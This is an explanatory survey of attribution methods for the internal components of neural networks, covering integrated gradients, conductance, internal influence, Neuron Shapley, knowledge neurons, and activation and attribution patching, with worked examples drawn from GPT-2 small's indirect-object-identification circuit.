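# Attribution over the internal components of neural networks: from neuron conductance to attribution patching

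## What is scored: components, interventions and gradients

Attribution methods divide a neural network's output among the things that produced it. The first methods scored inputs. For an image that a network labels "fireboat", they give each pixel a number for its share in that label. Researchers later applied the same calculations to the parts inside networks, above all inside transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. An internal part's score is meant to predict how the output would change if someone altered that part. Altering the part and measuring the change is more trustworthy but far slower. Most of the subject's difficulties come from differences between the predicted and measured changes.

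### Scores for inputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the usual definition of attribution. The network is a function $F$ of an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the baseline $x'$ is a second input that represents the absence of whatever $x$ contains. The baseline can be a black image for a vision model or an embedding vector of zeros for a text model. An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, where the $i$-th number is the contribution of feature $i$ to $F(x)$ relative to the baseline.

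In a linear model a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the distance it has moved from the baseline. A deep network has no fixed coefficients. The nearest thing it has is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the current input, and this gives the first formula, gradient times difference:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

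With a baseline of zero, this becomes "gradient times input". In a language model, each feature is the embedding vector of one token (a word or piece of a word), so the product is a dot product (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

The gradient at a single point can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times difference gives $x$, the only feature, a score of zero.

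Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output. For ordinary networks, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This method needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, compared with one for the simpler formula.

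Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the first input. A rival method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

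### Indirect object identification

The sensible next word after the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, performs it. The task has since been a standard test case for attribution inside language models.

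A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which the softmax function converts into a probability. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda pairs the prompt above (the clean input) with a corrupted input in which the final name is "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The metric $M$, the number whose change needs explaining, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

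Much of the model's work on this sentence consists of identifying it as English and predicting that a name should come next. That work should raise both names' logits about equally, so the subtraction cancels it. The subtraction does not cancel a constant bias in GPT-2 small that favors "John", the more common token, by about 1 logit, so Nanda also runs the prompts with the names' roles reversed and averages the results.

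If we apply integrated gradients to the input tokens, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, the second "John" receives the entire change in $M$, because the prompts differ only in that token and every other difference $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. This is correct, but it was already clear from the prompts. To find out how the model uses that token to produce its answer, we have to score parts of the model instead.

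### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into logits.

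Each layer has an attention stage and an MLP stage. Attention moves information between positions, and consists of heads that work in parallel: 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, 144 in all. At position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i$ from the stream at that position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Its output is

$$\text{out}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

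where $W_O$ is a learned matrix and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and values determine what it carries over. To say that a head "attends to" a token means that the weight $a_{ij}$ on that token is large.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) stage works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 3,072 in GPT-2 small. Before each stage, layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

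Most of this computation is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, which a gradient describes exactly. Gradient scores can be inaccurate at the other steps, which are the softmax, the product of attention weights and values, the neurons' activation function, and the division in layer normalization.

The researcher chooses what counts as a component. It can be a whole layer's output, an attention head, only the head's query, or a single neuron at a single position. Later methods also score individual weights, connections between components, and learned features, which are directions in activation space that a separate training procedure finds.

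Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-2 small's performance on IOI to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main route has three steps. First, at the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and record the position of the repeated name. Induction heads produce the same signal in another way, with help from previous token heads. Next, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 carry this signal to the final position, where it alters the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The three name mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. Two negative name mover heads do the reverse, making the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging prevents large losses when the model is wrong. They found the seventh class only when they started removing heads.

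### Patching, ablation and circuits

Activation patching measures a component's effect by swapping its activation, the value it takes on a given input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record $M$. Then run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value, let everything downstream recompute, and record $M$ once more. Write $a$ for the component's current activation and $\delta$ for the patch difference, the replacement minus the current value:

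$$\text{effect} = M(\text{run with } a \text{ replaced by } a + \delta) - M(\text{run without the patch})$$

Researchers usually divide the effect by the gap in $M$ between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the clean behavior. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. Researchers can also put corrupted activations into the clean run, which is called noising and tests something different.

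On the John and Mary pair, Nanda patches the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patching the position of the second "John" restores the answer. This changes fairly sharply at layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, and after that only patching the final position restores it.

Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe several ways of corrupting an IOI sentence. Swapping the last name traces the value and position of the indirect object. Replacing it with a third name, such as "Alice", leaves no repeated name, so patching also reveals the components that detect repetition. Neither change would reveal the components that recognize English, because both prompts are in English.

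Ablation, which is older and cruder than patching, replaces an activation with an uninformative value to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest value is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and preferred mean ablation. They averaged over sentences that contain three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repetition. Resample ablation inserts the component's value from another input, so it is effectively a patch. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that increases the model's loss least, and Gaussian noise added to the input embeddings.

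Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting prompts with noise and swapping names identified different sets of heads on IOI. Under noise, one early head that helps with the task appeared to harm it, probably because the noisy embeddings lie outside the training distribution. They recommend swapping tokens. Even with swaps, patching heads one at a time with the logit difference as the metric identified only one of the three name movers, so measured patches can also miss relevant heads.

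Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. Take a component with a single number as its activation, let $m$ be the midpoint between its values on the two prompts of a pair, and let $\Delta$ be the other prompt's value minus its own. A replacement value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 replaces the activation with its value on the other prompt. Zero and mean ablation correspond to doses that depend on the data and differ from prompt to prompt. Two studies that both report "ablating" a neuron may therefore have used quite different interventions.

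A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hypothesize carries out a behavior. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the metric remains, which is called faithfulness. The 26 IOI heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other heads are mean-ablated.

The seventh class of heads shows how ablation can mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the name. They labeled eight of these "backup name movers" and suspected that the model had developed them because of dropout, the random disabling of parts during training. Ahmad and colleagues instead propose that such heads oppose the signal all the time, and that ablation only reduces this opposition. Of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach, seven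 had a contribution that rose linearly as the upstream signal weakened, with no threshold at which a backup switches on. Either way, ablating heads one at a time is a poor method for finding them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking heads by their individual ablation effects identified the backup heads with an AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.60 under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation, with resampling and noise in between.

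A circuit also belongs to one particular set of weights. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, copied from another prompt, carry that prompt's answer along in over 90% of cases. GPT-2 small needs three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their random seed, need two each, although all six solve the task almost perfectly. (Three is far below 26 because this test asks which heads suffice to carry the answer, and leaves the rest of the model running.)

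### The cost of measuring everything

Every patch needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model. For the 14 tokens of the John and Mary prompt, patching each head of GPT-2 small at each position takes about 2,000 passes, which is easy to run. Doing the same for each neuron takes about 516,000. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1,200 heads, a 100-token prompt requires 120,000 passes for the heads alone. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand passes per second, patching them all would take a month and cover only one pair of prompts, while a reliable average needs many. Patching large blocks first and splitting up only those that matter saves many passes, so Nanda concedes that comparisons with brute force are a little unfair.

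Using gradients avoids the sweep. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of $M$ with respect to every activation in the model in one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Multiplying each slope by the patch difference $\delta$ estimates the effect of every patch at once. This method, called attribution patching, is gradient times difference again, with activations in place of input features. Some years earlier, conductance had extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons by measuring the share of an input attribution that flows through each one.

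## Neuron scores built from input attribution: conductance and internal influence

Integrated gradients splits the change in a network's output among the input features. All of that change passes through the hidden layers, so the same approach can measure how much of it passes through each neuron. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) named this amount the neuron's conductance.

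### Deriving conductance

Take a hidden layer with neurons $y_1, \dots, y_m$ that lies on every route from the input to the output. The chain rule splits the gradient for an input feature $x_i$ into one term per neuron:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

If we put this sum into the formula for integrated gradients and keep only the term for neuron $j$, we get the part of feature $i$'s attribution that flows through that neuron:

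$$\text{Cond}_{i}^{\,j} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both derivatives are evaluated at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the straight line from baseline to input. Summing the conductance over all input features gives the neuron's total conductance.

Conductance satisfies completeness, meaning that the conductances of all neurons in a layer sum to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$. Adding the terms for feature $i$ over all neurons restores the full gradient and so gives that feature's integrated gradient, and the integrated gradients of all features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This holds only if every path from input to output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every MLP, so the conductances of one MLP's neurons sum only to the part of the change that flows through them.

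A small network shows how this works. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and its output is their product, $F = h_1 h_2$. With the input (2, 1), the neurons have the values 3 and 1 and the output is 3. With the baseline (0, 0), everything is zero. Along the straight line between the two, $h_1 = 3\alpha$ and $h_2 = \alpha$. The gradient with respect to each neuron is the value of the other one, so $\partial F/\partial h_1 = \alpha$ and $\partial F/\partial h_2 = 3\alpha$. The integrals come out as follows:

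| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Sum (integrated gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $x_1$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| From $x_2$ | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Sum (conductance) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each neuron has a conductance of 1.5, and the two conductances sum to the output of 3. Gradient times activation, computed at the input itself, instead gives each neuron a score of 3, because $h_1$ has a gradient of 1 and an activation of 3, while $h_2$ has a gradient of 3 and an activation of 1. Zeroing either neuron also lowers the output by 3, because the product becomes zero.

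The two sets of scores differ because the output needs both neurons. Ablating either one removes the whole product, so each ablation effect is 3 and the two add up to 6. Conductance instead splits the 3 between the neurons. The ablation effect is the right score for predicting what happens when $h_1$ is set to zero, since the conductance of 1.5 is only half the actual change. Conductance is the right score for dividing the output into parts that add up to it.

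Redundant neurons reverse the pattern. Suppose $F = h_1 + h_2 - h_1 h_2$ and both neurons go from 0 to 1. Either neuron alone brings the output to 1, so zeroing only one changes nothing. Gradient times activation is also zero for each neuron, but conductance gives each neuron one half.

### Tests on an image network and a sentiment network

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores: the activation itself, gradient times activation, and internal influence, which averages $\partial F/\partial y$ along the path but leaves out the change in activation. They used an Inception network trained to classify photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and scored its filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters ranked highest by each score, ablated them one at a time,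 and correlated the scores with the drops in the predicted label's logit. They ran a similar test with 100 inputs on a review-sentiment classifier with 256 filters.

They also tested whether the scores identify filters that matter for a whole category. For a set of five labels, they selected the filters with the highest total scores and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. The accuracies below combine four such sets.

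| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

The filters chosen by conductance were the best for classification, but gradient times activation predicted the effects of ablation better. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this advantage an artifact, because ablating filters one at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient. That is a fair defense of conductance as a way to divide credit, but it is not much help to a researcher who wants to predict single ablations, since gradient times activation was more accurate for that purpose and takes less compute.

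Ablating several filters together gave conductance more support. Ablating an average of only 3.7 of the highest-conductance filters, out of 5,484, changed the image network's prediction, and only 3 of the 100 images required more than ten. Ablating the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for just 5 images.

The sentiment network was more redundant, with many filters contributing to each prediction. Nearly all of them pushed consistently toward either positive or negative sentiment across about 4,000 examples. Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked for filters with high conductance for the phrase "not bad". The sentences that most engaged those filters were largely ones with negations, such as "it 's never boring".

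The conductance paper raises two theoretical objections to gradient times activation. The first is saturation. The score is zero where the output has gone flat, while conductance still counts the earlier rise. The second is overshooting, where the score exceeds the output itself. For example, an output of $\max(y - 1, 0)$ stays at zero until $y$ passes 1. At $y = 1.1$ the output is only 0.1, but gradient times activation gives $y$ a score of 1.1.

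### The path integral over a neuron's activations

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation test to 100 images because conductance was slow to compute. Their formula contains the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input feature, and standard software does not calculate these derivatives efficiently. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance can be computed without them.

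Their proof takes two steps. On the straight line, feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so that factor equals $dx_i/d\alpha$. Moving the sum over features inside the integral then gives

$$\text{Cond}^{\,j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

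By the chain rule, the bracketed term is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input moves. Total conductance is therefore integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path the activations take. Shrikumar and colleagues call this form neuron integrated gradients.

A neuron's conductance can be approximated by running the network on $n$ evenly spaced inputs between the baseline and the actual input, multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron's activation at each input by the change in that activation since the previous input, and adding up the products. One backward pass per input gives the gradients for all neurons. In the product example, the sum for each neuron is 1.65 with 10 steps and 1.515 with 100, while the true value is 1.5.

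A neuron's activation can rise and then fall even as the input moves in a straight line. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this takes conductance outside the monotone paths that the theory of integrated gradients usually assumes. They show that the original argument for path methods borrowed a theorem about cost sharing, in which the function can never decrease. Neural networks violate that assumption, so the theorem needs an extra axiom to apply to them. They also cite work showing that other single paths besides the straight line satisfy the original axioms.

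Unlike patching, conductance depends on how activations change between the baseline and the input, so it can give a nonzero score to a neuron whose activation is the same at both. Let $x$ go from 0 to 1, with neurons $y = x(1 - x)$ and $z = x$ and output $F = yz$. The neuron $y$ is zero at both ends, so replacing its activation with its baseline value changes nothing. Its conductance is still −1/6, which cancels the +1/6 of $z$.

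Shrikumar and colleagues compared their method with DeepLIFT, an older technique that replaces gradients with its own rules for passing credit backward, so that the scores add up without averaging. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, and set them to their black-image values. They measured each method's error as the gap between the actual change in the output and the sum of those neurons' scores.

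| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| Gradient times difference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |

DeepLIFT had the lowest error by a wide margin in the second layer. Integrating the gradient gave no improvement over the plain gradient here and took 40 times as long, although Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would shorten the running time. They warn against generalizing from this result, because they expect saturation to hurt the plain gradient elsewhere. Their main reservation about DeepLIFT is that its scores depend on how a network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

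Lundstrom and colleagues extended the method to parts of an input, such as one region of an image. In the table for the product example, this means adding up only some of the rows. The result shows which neurons the region's attribution passes through. To limit the computation, they slightly change only the pixels in that region at each step and measure how the neurons respond. For a photograph of two traffic lights, they removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that scored highest for the right-hand light. The network's confidence in its answer rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and its attributions moved to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions. The test covers one image and relies on integrated gradients again, so it shows consistency more than correctness.

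Researchers have since applied conductance to language models. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses it to measure how much each token position matters at each layer, and *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies it to models that rank search results. The second paper also describes a refinement that places most of the steps where the model's decision changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled use of integrated gradients inside a network, but notes that recent benchmarks use subtly different path averages instead.

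### Internal influence

A few months before the conductance paper, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, had proposed a score with no baseline. Cut the network at a layer, so that $F(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ computes the layer's activations $z$ and $g$ does the rest. Then choose a distribution of interest $P$, which says which inputs the explanation should cover. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is its average gradient over those inputs:

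$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

If $P$ is a single input, this is the ordinary gradient. $P$ can also be all images of one class, or the straight line from a baseline to an input. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the straight-line version, which gives 0.5 for $h_1$ and 1.5 for $h_2$ in the product example.

Leino and colleagues prove that only this formula satisfies their axioms. One axiom requires that in a linear model an input's influence equals its coefficient. Another requires the score to depend only on gradients at inputs that $P$ includes, because a network's behavior away from realistic inputs is unpredictable.

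To test the score, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential neurons for a class, both positive and negative, in a 4,096-neuron layer of the image network VGG16, and zeroed the others. The share of chainsaw images that the network recognized rose from 14% to 71%, and the share of pelican images from 65% to 95%, with no false positives. Selecting neurons by activation instead raised these shares to only 21% and 79%. The best selections used less than a quarter of the layer's neurons, and as few as 1% could match the original network. They chose the number of neurons that gave the best result for each class, which probably inflates the gains somewhat.

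Researchers can also use internal influence to answer narrower questions by changing the output they explain. When the output was the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential group of neurons responded to the car's roof.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron computes $y = -x$, the output equals $y$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The output falls by 1, yet the neuron's influence is +1 because internal influence leaves out the change in the neuron's activation. They blame the same omission for the negative correlation on the sentiment network.

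Leino and colleagues reply that their score measures influence, while conductance measures attribution. Influence is how sensitive the output is to a neuron, and attribution is how much of the output is due to it. They see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the change in the output, and note that some accepted measures of a voter's power in game theory don't add up this way either. They also object that integrated gradients can average over unrealistic inputs on the path from the baseline.

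The distinction holds in the example, where an influence of +1 correctly predicts that raising $y$ would raise the output. But internal influence alone still doesn't predict the effect of an ablation, because that effect also depends on how far the ablation moves the activation.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, find fault with both scores. They argue that gradient-based methods capture interactions only between neurons in nearby layers, mostly explain one input at a time, and require a metric with a gradient, which rules out accuracy. (The second point applies less to internal influence, which averages over any set of inputs.)

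Their alternative comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set $S$ work normally and all others are fixed at their mean outputs. With $n$ neurons in the full set $N$, the score of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

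Equivalently, the Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the improvement in performance when it is switched on, averaged over all orders of switching on the neurons one at a time. In the product example, with zero as the "off" value, whichever neuron is switched on first adds nothing and the other adds 3, so each scores 1.5. Conductance gives the same scores here, but the two methods can differ. If the output were $h_1^2 h_2$, which is 9 at the same activations, conductance would give 6 to $h_1$ and 3 to $h_2$, while the Shapley value would give 4.5 to each.

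The exact formula is impossible to compute for a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and concentrate on filters that might be among the top 100. They also treat contributions to badly damaged networks as zero. Inception-v3, a later version of the network above, stops working after losing about 10% of its 17,216 filters at random. In practice, the scores therefore average over nearly intact networks.

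Removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Reducing accuracy to chance required removing 30 filters when they were ranked by Shapley value and twice as many when they were ranked by conductance. In a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces, removing the filters with the most harmful Shapley values raised accuracy on a demographically balanced test set from 84.9% to 91.7%. Choosing filters by conductance raised it to only 88.7%, after 105 filters were removed.

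These tests suit Neuron Shapley because they remove filters, and it scores filters by the effect of removing them. The claim that the two methods need about the same amount of computation is weaker. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million passes through the network for each method, but they computed conductance separately for every filter. The method of Shrikumar and colleagues would need 5,000 gradient evaluations for all the filters together, using Ghorbani and Zou's 100 images at 50 steps each.

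### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for facts inside BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks in text. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored each MLP neuron at the blank's position. If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $w$, the score is

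$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial w}(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha$$

This resembles conductance, except that only one neuron's value changes while the others in its layer keep their normal values. The integral therefore equals exactly $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the effect of zeroing that neuron. In the product example, it would give 3 for each neuron instead of 1.5. Two forward passes would be enough to measure it, without gradients.

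Dai and colleagues probably did not compute it quite this way. They approximate the integral in 20 steps and report taking 13.3 seconds per fact with 9 prompts, which is far too little time to vary each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately. If they instead scaled all the neurons in a layer together, their scores divide shared credit among the neurons, as conductance does.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across many phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact, mostly in the top layers. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons selected by activation alone had almost no effect. Some of this difference follows from the selection, since the score roughly measures the effect of zeroing a neuron. Better evidence comes from text they collected from the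 web, where the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact and close to zero on sentences that mentioned only the first half. They also changed a fact to a chosen false one in 34% of attempts by editing these neurons' output weights.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that the method finds neurons with real effects but deny that those neurons store knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar and found one BERT neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plurals such as "these", so grammar was as sharply localized as facts. Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but does not have to. This effect suggests a statistical association between words more than a rule of grammar. Zeroing shifted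 the model's probabilities but flipped at most 5.2% of the grammatical predictions.

Redundancy also complicates the search. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) identifies pairs of neurons where suppressing either one alone has little effect, but suppressing both clearly lowers the probability of the right answer. The paper concludes that such neurons store the same fact.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the search in the last MLP of GPT-2 small and found the opposite of what we would expect if the neurons stored facts. The same eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 unrelated facts, and zeroing a prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons contain no facts but affect factual answers strongly because they push the model toward common function words. Interactions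 among the 20 neurons, or a ranking that ignores sign, could also explain why zeroing them raised the probability. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT works the same way.

Neurons for particular entities do seem to exist in at least one larger model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, that respond to a single entity even when its name is misspelled, abbreviated or in another language. Suppressing these neurons makes the model forget facts about that entity in particular, and activating just one is often enough to make the model recall those facts. The paper describes the neurons as access points for facts, and finds them for many entities but not all.

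## Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency: three meanings of importance

In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the entity neurons tests whether they are necessary, while activating one of them tests whether it is sufficient. A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The gradient measures a third property, how sensitive the output is to a small change in the component. Researchers call a component "important" on the basis of any of these three properties.

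### Definitions

Take a clean and a corrupted prompt, and let $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{corr}}$ be a component's activations on them. Sensitivity is the gradient $\partial M/\partial a$, the rate at which the metric changes when the activation moves slightly and the later parts of the model respond. Necessity is the amount the metric loses when we remove the component from the clean run, which here means giving it its corrupted activation. Sufficiency is the amount the metric recovers when we restore the component's clean activation in the corrupted run:

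$$\text{necessity} = M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{clean}}(a \leftarrow a_{\text{corr}})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = M_{\text{corr}}(a \leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}) - M_{\text{corr}}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether a part of the network is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Noising damages one part of a run that otherwise works, so if the metric drops, that part was necessary. Denoising repairs one part of a run in which everything else still reflects the wrong prompt, so if the metric recovers, that part was enough by itself.

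Both results depend on the prompts and on the replacement value. A head that recognizes English scores zero on both tests in the IOI task, but setting its output to zero might still ruin the model's answer.

### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how much noising and denoising can differ. In simple numerical versions, two inputs, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The OR circuit, $M = \min(1, a + b)$, outputs 1 if either input is 1, while the AND circuit, $M = \max(0, a + b - 1)$, requires both to be 1. Both circuits therefore output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

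| Score for input $a$ | OR: $\min(1, a+b)$ | AND: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed from the clean run (noising) | 0 | 1 |
| Recovery when restored to the corrupted run (denoising) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean point | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the corrupted point | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR circuit, removing $a$ leaves $M$ at 1 because $b$ is still present, and restoring $a$ to the corrupted run raises $M$ from 0 to 1. In the AND circuit, removing $a$ lowers $M$ to 0, and restoring $a$ alone leaves $M$ at 0.

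The gradients follow the same pattern. At the clean point, $a + b$ is 2, where the OR circuit is flat and the AND circuit has a slope of 1. At the corrupted point, $a + b$ is 0, where the OR circuit has a slope of 1 and the AND circuit is flat. Each patch moves $a$ by 1, so the gradient at the clean point correctly predicts the effect of noising, and the gradient at the corrupted point correctly predicts the effect of denoising. This agreement depends on the numbers chosen here. With $M = \min(1, a + b/2)$, removing $a$ lowers $M$ from 1 to 0.5, but the gradient at the clean point is zero because $M$ is saturated there.

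Averaging the gradient along the straight line from the corrupted point to the clean one gives 0.5 for each input in both circuits, because each circuit's output is constant along half of that line. These scores satisfy completeness, but they match neither the loss from removing an input nor the recovery from restoring it. They are also the same for both circuits, even though the circuits behave in opposite ways. The Shapley value, which for two inputs is the average of the noising and denoising effects, is also 0.5.

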